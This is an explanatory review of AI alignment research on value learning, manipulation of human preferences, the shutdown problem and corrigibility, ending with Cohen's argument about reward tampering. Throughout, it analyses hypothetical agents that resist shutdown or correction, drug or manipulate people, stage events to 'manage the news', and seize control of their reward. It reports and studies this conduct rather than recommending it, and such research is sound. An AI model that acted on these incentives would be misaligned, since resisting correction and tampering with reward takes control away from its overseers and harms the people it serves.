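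Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation has to contain the size of this bias for chocolate and for wine, and of every other bias in every situation. People and cultures disagree about what is rational, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The policy alone doesn't determine which of these judgements to use, so choosing one adds information. If the choice added 100 bits, the reasonable explanation would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable than a degenerate one. The claim that reasonable explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

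Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Counting running time toward a program's complexity still leaves the degenerate pairs among the simplest. Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since (p_π, 0) has the simplest possible reward function and the other two degenerate pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but designers could expect new degenerate pairs that split the complexity evenly. The result also depends on the programming language. The right pair would be the simplest in a language built to describe it in a single symbol, but building that language would require already knowing the right pair.

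### Adding assumptions about people

People routinely judge what others want and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, specify which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The practical reply to their result is to give the agent a few such assumptions and let it infer the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes.

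Another kind of assumption concerns the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the winning hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same action.

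The difference would show in the algorithm Alice used. In one version she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An agent that could read the algorithm might therefore learn what her choice doesn't reveal, but it would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a human brain has no labels. In practice an observer would wait for a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards, but would still rely on assumptions about how motives show in behaviour.

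Finding the right reward function doesn't remove the agent's reason to take control of people. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour scores very badly on their own reward function, for example through drugs, extreme propaganda or coercive brain surgery. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 10 to the agent. The agent could instead make them pursue an easier goal, which is worth 9 by their original values. If there is a 0.01 probability that they truly value that goal after the change, and it would then be worth 200, overriding them is worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, which is more than leaving them alone. The agent can also choose the new goal, so it can look for one that makes this sum large.

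The agent may have a reason to take over even if it is certain of the person's values. If someone's mistakes leave them with 6 points out of a possible 10, as measured by those values, an agent that made them choose perfectly would gain 4 points. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their definition of an override even includes failing to make someone perfectly rational, because it doesn't account for mental integrity or self-determination.

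### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Abram Demski's online post *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is that an ordinary reinforcement learner gains by hacking its reward system. Scoring plans with the agent's current utility function, as Schmidhuber proposed, solves this problem. The function can include uncertainty about what people want, and Demski counts the cooperative game between human and robot as an example of this approach.

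The hard problem is to define how much a person likes a plan when the agent can manipulate whatever the definition refers to. The agent in the heroin model has solved the easy problem, because it leaves its code and sensors alone and correctly follows the utility function it has inferred. It fails because, under that function, a drugged person's behaviour counts as a reliable sign of what they want.

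Demski shows that the same difficulty arises when the goal has nothing to do with people's feelings. Suppose an agent learns to build bridges from examples that people have labelled. If it judges situations in its model of the world, as Hibbard's agent does, a video of a bridge won't satisfy it. But it might learn that "building a bridge" means "being in a situation that people labelled as building a bridge". This interpretation always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one does. More examples can't rule it out, because people have to label those too.

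Demski suggests asking people about imaginary situations, including worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge under the intended meaning, but not if "bridge" means whatever people label a bridge. For this to work, the agent must describe its model of the situation in terms people can understand, which is a large problem. Learning from people's approval of individual actions also changes the source of the feedback, but the agent then needs a model of human judgement that it can trust. Demski thinks progress on the hard problem requires changing how feedback reaches the agent, because a designer who patches each failure separately will keep finding new ones.

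### Whose values count when values change?

Even an agent that knew what a person would want in every state of mind would have to decide which of those wants to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by assuming that the agent has such knowledge. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food.

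The model adds a variable θ to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at 100. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0, that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system makes three choices:

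| Values used to score the three steps | Always show the material | Always do nothing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial values | −300 | 0 | do nothing |
| His values at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | show it |
| His final values | 300 | 0 | show it |
| The values he would have had without the system | −300 | 0 | do nothing |
| Values the designers consider correct | −300 or 300 | 0 | depends on the designers |

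Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the second row, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Training language models on people's comparisons of finished answers comes closer to the third row. If designers first learn a model of someone's preferences and then train a system to satisfy it over a long period, they are using something like the first row.

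Using Bob's initial values seems the safest option in the table only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him back against his current wishes. Hibbard's first remedy, in which present-day people score the future, has the same weakness.

Scoring by initial values doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he is. By his initial values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores each step at −10. The assistant gets no reward for the change in his values itself, which is a side effect of giving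 him what he first wanted.

Scoring by the values a person would have had without the system is close to Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual repair, which defines the right goal by what would have happened under a default policy. It allows values to develop naturally, so it locks in less. But without his assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. Scored by that ambition, the assistant would still push him into a life he comes to hate. An uninfluenceable process removes the agent's motive to change people's values to get an easier goal, but the agent can still change them while pursuing the goal it has.

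The designers could instead choose one set of values as correct, such as those the person would endorse after ideal reflection or without cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works if the chosen values lead to good behaviour. But the designers then have to defend their choice, and values that nobody yet holds are hard to specify. If they choose Derek's ambition as the standard, for example, the assistant still makes him miserable.

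They can't make this choice from the mathematics alone. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, every number in the table could stay the same, but many people would now want the system to continue, just as nobody objected to the agent that gave away a sock. Adding Bob's state of mind to the description of the world doesn't help, because scoring the whole course of events still requires deciding how much each version of Bob counts.

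### Looking less far ahead

Designers might hope to avoid these problems by making the system short-sighted. If each step is scored by Bob's values at that step, converting him gives a net gain only from the third step onwards, because the first two steps add up to −100 + 100, which is no better than doing nothing. A system that planned only two steps ahead would have no reason to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't change back after switching. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will influence the person if doing so eventually leads to a higher average reward per step than the best policy that never influences them. Suppose influence lowers the reward by 100 at first and raises it by 1 on each later step. The gains make up for the initial loss after 100 steps, however much the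 person disliked the change beforehand.

But some influence takes only one step. Clickbait attracts a user immediately, then makes them distrust the system's later recommendations. A system keeps showing clickbait if its horizon is too short to include this loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. No single horizon removes every harmful incentive, so the best length depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given setting.

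### Influence or inaction

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by R_θ. Every version of the person must think the system at least as good as no system. Among the policies that pass, the designers then choose one that they can't improve for some version without making it worse for another.

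Suppose the system could also show Bob a cooking video, which his natural self scores at 5 and the conspiracy theorist scores at 2. Showing it three times passes the test because it is worth 15 to his natural self and 6 to the conspiracy theorist, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Showing conspiracy theories fails because his natural self scores three showings at −300. Under this test, a tutor could still change what a pupil values, provided that the pupil would prefer having the tutor under both the old values and the new ones.

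In practice, the standard may allow very few policies. With only the two original options, doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob. The piano lessons fail as well, since the Bob who hates them scores them at −300. Adding another possible state of mind can only make the test harder to pass, and a person can reach many strange ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

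Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each one either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so restrictive that it often left the system with nothing to do. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Designers who want a useful system therefore have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers take some comfort from the fact that people help friends whose values are changing, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of how to do it.

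### Teaching and manipulation under a ban

A ban on influence avoids this decision only if it can separate manipulation from legitimate ways of changing someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's values develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. By this definition, a good teacher and a manipulator both influence people. One of their eight objectives forbids all influence, then maximises the person's rewards as the person scores them at each step. In most of their examples, this leaves the system no choice but to do nothing.

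Everitt and Hutter's consistency test has a similar difficulty when the evidence is human behaviour. In that case, B is the agent's prediction of what a person will do, and C depends on the model of human choice as well as the prior over values.

Consider a person who probably dislikes opera. C gives a probability of 0.2 that they will ask for a ticket. The agent can offer a course that teaches them to follow the music, or secretly give them a drug that makes any music thrilling. It predicts that either will raise the probability to 0.9:

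| Action | Chance of asking for a ticket under B | Chance under C | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| Offer the course | 0.9 | 0.2 | no |
| Give the drug | 0.9 | 0.2 | no |

The test bans both actions because it detects only that the person will behave differently. To allow the course, the designers could add to the model of human choice the assumption that many people would enjoy opera but don't know it until they learn to follow the music. If C then gave 0.9 after the course, the course would pass. But the same change for the drug would let it pass too. The test can enforce the difference between teaching and manipulation only if the designers have already built that difference into C.

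The heroin model leads to the same conclusion. If the designers infer the prior from people's reactions with and without heroin, they get the compound function. B and C then agree in both cases, and the test allows the agent to force the drug on people. If the designers instead use only people whom the agent leaves alone, and assume that mild dislike fully describes how those people value heroin, C predicts that a drugged person will avoid heroin while B predicts that they will desperately seek it, so the test bans the drug. The test therefore protects people only if the designers have already decided that addiction doesn't reveal what someone values.

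People can help with such decisions, because they have preferences about how their own preferences change. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, she was saying which of her future wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can't express this directly, so they suggest letting reward functions score the change from one set of values to another. Someone could then approve of the opera course and reject the drug, though both lead to the same taste in music. But an agent can also influence which changes people approve of. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It calms her worries, and she ends up content with what it did, although she might have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

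## Does the agent remain open to correction?

Designers who give an agent a bad prior over values, or a bad model of human choice, will want to correct the error once they see how the agent behaves. Critics argue that a value learner may resist the correction. If the agent is confident in the values it has learned, it will expect the correction to lead to worse outcomes by those values.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with corrections despite the usual reasons to resist them. Almost any goal gives an agent such reasons. An agent that maximises a utility function U will usually achieve more of U if it keeps maximising U, so it has a reason to resist a switch to another function, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it the other function.

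A corrigible agent must meet four criteria:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It stays correctable as it changes, and builds other agents only if they are correctable too.

Uncertainty about the utility function doesn't guarantee that an agent remains open to correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can stop it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off because it was drugging people.

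They also reject penalties for deception. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers would look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. They think designers shouldn't build an agent that runs this search, even if they expect the search to fail. The same criticism applies to Everitt and Hutter's ban, because their chess program would still gain by rigging its sensor if it could get around the test.

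### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study corrigibility in miniature with an agent that has a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. They want a utility function with these properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
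4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

One approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 units if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can lower this chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9 by giving up 1 unit of its normal goal.

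| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where it values both outcomes equally. It tries to prevent a press if the compensation is too low and to cause one if the compensation is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do harm so that its programmers press it.

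### Utility indifference

A payment of 10 stops working as soon as the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong introduced, recalculates the payment to match them. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S a function that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button after the agent's first action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

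The first term compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press. The second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same whether or not anyone presses the button, and the value of each first action is

V(a) = E[U_N | no press, a]

The agent won't give up any utility to change the probability that the button is pressed. It also shuts down after a press, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does next. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this version of the technique.

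The agent won't give up any normal utility to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop command would raise normal utility by 0.1 units. Without that command, a shutdown would be worth 1,000 units less under U_S. The correction would rise by 1,000.1 units to keep shutdown and continued operation equal in value, so the agent would leave the command out.

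The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin flip is worth 10 to it for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so V(a) is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. Some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this fault, but "Corrigibility" describes the failure to preserve shutdown as harder to fix.

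Armstrong's own indifferent agent extends the idea to value changes in general. Armstrong notes that a value learner can be modelled as a series of agents, each using new information to determine its successor's values. An indifferent agent receives compensation at each change. If it expects 8 under its present values and 5 under the new ones, the compensation is 3. If it expects 12 under the new ones, the compensation is −4. It expects 8 in total either way, so it neither seeks nor resists the change. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids the problem with the machinery, but can still make an agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Indifference also gives an agent no reason to check that it has received the right instruction.

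*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two alternatives to indifference. One is an agent that behaves as if it will never be shut down or modified, like the agents in Everitt and colleagues' work that ignore changes to their reward function. The other is an agent uncertain about its reward function that learns about it from a person.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is uncertain about the value of its actions might want people to be able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

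A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which gives these values:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than either alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

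The result requires the human's choice to depend on U. If a random event such as lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting for it would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the robot would get from the better of acting and switching itself off.

People also make mistakes. Suppose U is either +10 or −10, and the human makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time. If the robot is 60 percent confident that the action is good, acting is worth

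0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5

so the robot defers. At 99 percent confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so it acts without permission. By its own estimate, the human would wrongly stop a good action 4.95 percent of the time and rightly stop a bad one only 0.95 percent of the time.

If the robot's confidence is p and the human's error rate is e, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). The robot therefore prefers to defer only while p is below 1 − e, which is 95 percent here. It stops deferring once it considers itself less likely to be wrong than the human.

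Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises. A correction is any case where the human overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows, and less attractive as the human's choices become less closely related to U.

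Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible about people's preferences, because a robot that knows too little about them can't choose useful actions to propose. In simulations, this problem was worse when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Misleading answers and unwanted information

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of misleading answers can make an agent stop deferring to its user. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40. If she always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives a misleading answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Her answer might be misleading because the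 communication channel is noisy, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself.

The assistant in this example still values information. At an error rate of 2 percent, hearing her answer and then deciding for itself would be worth 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said, while deferring to her would be worth only about 39.7. An agent can therefore have a reason to listen to people without having a reason to obey them.

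Neth also doubts that every agent would want to listen. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer to avoid information that might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will update correctly.

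### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. The online article *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an agent considers three utility functions equally likely to be right, and knows that people will pursue the right one if they switch the agent off. The agent scores 1 for pursuing the right function and 0 for pursuing a wrong one. A compromise between the three would score 0.4, and people acting without the agent would score 0.7.

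| Agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick one function and pursue it | 0.33 |
| Pursue a compromise | 0.4 |
| Let people switch it off | 0.7 |
| Stay on, learn the right function by watching people, then pursue it | 1 |

The last option leads the agent to resist being switched off, which it would otherwise accept. It resists because it expects to do better than people once it has learned what it can from them.

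The result may be good if the right function is one of the three, but if the agent's prior and learning rule lead it to the wrong function, it will pursue that function as firmly as if its designers had written it by hand. An agent that foresees which function it will learn has a motive to pursue that function from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. This agent has a reason to ask about colours but none to stop making paperclips.

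If designers made the agent believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people, it would see no relation between people's behaviour and that function, and would have no reason to expect good results from letting them take over. Replacing the agent's prior with a better one doesn't avoid the problem either, because the agent judges the replacement by the prior it already has.

According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, the agent would have to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after accounting for the attempted shutdown. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't believe this, because they always expect to do best by acting on all the evidence.

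### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove a robot's motive to obey. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a robot maximises a human's hidden reward function. In Carey's version, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1, and the human recommends one of them.

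In 10 percent of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty robot thinks that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes this action whatever the human recommends. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. If the working robot always makes the right choice, the average result is

0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−50)) = −1.05

Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot treats the command as information about θ, and no value of θ makes shutting down look better than continuing.

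Carey then considers several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command | Average of 0.9, if the robot can't avoid situations where the command works |
| The same, but the robot can avoid those situations | The faulty robot avoids them, and the average is negative |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Working and faulty robots both shut down, for an average of 0 |
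| Pay the robot what it would have earned by continuing | Works if avoiding the button costs a little, fails if avoiding it earns a little |

The result in the last row could depend on something trivial, such as whether the robot can find another use for the button's parts. The repair uses a simple form of indifference, in which the robot's reward is fixed at what it expects once it has reached the button. Carey also considers keeping the robot exactly indifferent at all times, but then its preferences often wouldn't determine what it should do.

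The off-switch game theorem doesn't cover the faulty robot, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey points out that designers want a shutdown button for cases where such assumptions have failed. He recommends a small, separate module with verifiable code that would work even if the prior or the reward function were wrong. The rest of the system would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

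### Can uncertainty be enough?

Supporters of uncertain agents can reply that a broad prior would prevent many of these failures. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about the human's utilities. It also warns against machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, since the robot in the earlier example was still uncertain at 99 percent confidence. Carey argues that a corrigible agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about all those possibilities is intractable.

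Another reply is that the human only needs to be nearly rational. In the ±10 example, if the human's error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the robot keeps deferring until it is 99.9 percent confident. This helps with a robot that is moderately overconfident, but not with one that is certain of the wrong answer.

Some supporters argue that a well-informed agent should sometimes stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. Neth accepts that such an agent acts rationally by its own beliefs. But if its designers made it 99 percent confident when the evidence supported only 60 percent, it would act without asking and get an average payoff of 2 instead of 5.5. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's values correctly. When people's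 answers are misleading, designers have to get the agent's prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

A related proposal makes the robot follow the human's suggestions for a trial period, then act on its own only if its model has predicted those suggestions well. Carey describes a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it chooses the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down after the trial.

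*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defends the original idea for the cases that matter most. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about people's preferences should take it seriously. The ±10 example supports this if the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10. At 99 percent confidence, acting is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, while deferring to a human who errs 5 percent of the time is still worth about 8.9.

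This defence relies on the agent counting the catastrophe as bad, which Carey's faulty robot doesn't do. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want and still care enough about them to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He thinks people who expect more extreme failures need to defend that assumption. Carey's example shows that a single error could be enough to cause such a failure, but it doesn't show how likely designers are to make one and miss it.

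### When protection from manipulation blocks repair

Armstrong and colleagues warned that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers therefore can't easily protect the process from manipulation while keeping the power to repair it.

Consider again the child choosing between banking, where success is worth 10, and medicine, where it is worth 1. Suppose that working in the wrong career is worth 0, and that the designers told the child to follow the mother's advice but later decide that they should have chosen the father. The table shows how the child would value its prospects before and after the correction:

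| Learning process | Correction from banker to doctor | Correction from doctor to banker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: the mother's answer is right | 10 to 0, so the child resists | 1 to 0, so the child resists |
| People can change the rule, and the child judges by its later values | 10 to 1, so the child resists | 1 to 10, so the child seeks it |
| The same, with compensation for each change | 10 to 10, so the child is indifferent | 1 to 1, so the child is indifferent |

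If the rule is fixed, the child has no reason to accept the designers' change of mind, because it is not evidence of what the mother would say. If people can change the rule, the child accepts a correction only when it leads to an easier goal.

A counterfactual rule, based on what the designers would choose if the agent had never influenced them, would let the agent learn from an honest correction. But the designers still couldn't repair a badly chosen default policy.

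Everitt and Hutter's consistency test can also block correction. If the agent foresees that meeting its designers will lead them to give rewards that don't match its prior, the test rules out the meeting, just as it ruled out the opera course. The designers could replace the prior, but nothing in the test gives the agent a reason to let them.

### Adding a safety layer

Compensation is one way to keep an agent open to correction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses a related approach in a safety layer for utility-maximising agents. The layer counteracts the agent's incentive to stop authorised people from changing its initial goals and constraints. Designers could then start with an imperfect utility function and improve it as they discovered errors.

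Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes" and illustrates it with a simulator. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, unlike the agent that left the stop command out of its machinery. In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how an agent could fail gracefully after a successful attack.

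The layer makes the agent's goals changeable, so it doesn't make learning uninfluenceable. It is meant to remove the agent's reason to interfere with the changes. People still have to notice what is wrong and choose a better utility function, and the layer provides no way to check whether their choice is right.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that designers shouldn't combine safety and usefulness in a single reward. Suppose an agent can shut down for a reward of 0, or rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice as high as any it could earn normally. Suppose also that its reward function mistakenly gives positive scores to some catastrophes. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five shutdown requirements across environments of this kind.

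His design instead uses five separate utility functions, in order of priority:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

Each priority has a weight large enough to prevent lower priorities from overriding it. For example, say the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights for deference, truth, caution and the task are 73, 42, 41 and 1. Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, so acting lowers the total score by 2 × 73 = 146. The most the agent could gain from truth, caution and the task together is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145. It therefore waits, even where the robot with 99 percent confidence went ahead.

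Nayebi's agent stays obedient however unreliable the human is, but obedience doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but incorrigible. To show that his agent benefits people on average, he assumes that the human always switches it off when that is the better choice given what the human knows, and that shutting down immediately does no harm on average. The agent also waits for approval whenever it can, so people have to review its actions. Carey had objected to a similar rule because it defeats the purpose of giving a system autonomy.

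A real agent would have to learn these utility functions. In the one-step case, Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the errors in learning and planning. The learning error is the largest error over all possible courses of events, so designers can't measure it by testing typical cases. Nayebi accepts that reward hacking then becomes a problem of data coverage and evaluation. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. But if attackers can modify the agent, no general method can determine whether a modified version will ever stop being corrigible, though designers can still check its behaviour over a limited period.

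*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task. It models the problem as a game in which a robot assists a human, and each of the robot's actions includes deciding whether to shut down. The shutdown command works like an emergency stop, with a utility that doesn't depend on the task.

Another approach removes the agent's preference for running longer. Thorstad reviews work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without preferring shorter or longer runs. The agents learned to choose randomly between run lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown just to run longer.

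Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less useful. If a short run yields 1 coin and a longer one yields 10, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 10. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. He argues that designers need better evidence of how strongly agents resist shutdown before they can judge whether this loss is acceptable.

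## Do trained systems behave as the theory assumes?

The agents in these proposals have explicit beliefs, a stated prior over candidate utility functions and a planner that maximises expected value. Today's language models have none of these as separate parts. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. Its developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The model usually doesn't observe the reward, and once training stops, rewards no longer change it.

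A trained system could behave as the theory assumes if it learned in training to pursue reward and work out where it comes from. Researchers disagree about how likely that is.

### Why an advanced agent might seize its reward signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give the most explicit argument that reward tampering will happen. They conclude from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning far ahead in an unknown environment, would take control of the source of its reward and cause everyone to die.

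In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both explanations fit equally well until something comes between the camera and the box. If the agent holds a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward matches the number on the paper, and the agent rejects the first explanation. Its best plan is then to control what the camera reads for as long as possible, which includes stopping people from interfering.

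The camera hypothesis scores states by what the sensor reports, so it closely resembles the utility function that Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep out of their agent's candidates. Cohen's argument requires the agent to take this hypothesis seriously and have the means and motive to act on it. He defends the six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and describes cases where they could fail.

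| Assumption about the agent | Cohen's reason | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | Hard jobs, such as treating a depressed patient, require it | Narrow tasks where the agent never has to work out what earns reward |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Acting competently requires choosing well what to find out | Pessimistic agents, or agents that stay close to imitating people |
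| It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | A brilliant agent can usually find a cheap experiment | Short-sighted agents, or agents that have stopped learning |
| It has some way to take control of its reward | A rich enough set of actions probably includes one, unless theory rules it out | Designers seal the agent and its operator in a box during each task |
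| It can defeat people who try to stop it | Stronger players beat weaker ones when winning is possible | AI never becomes that capable |

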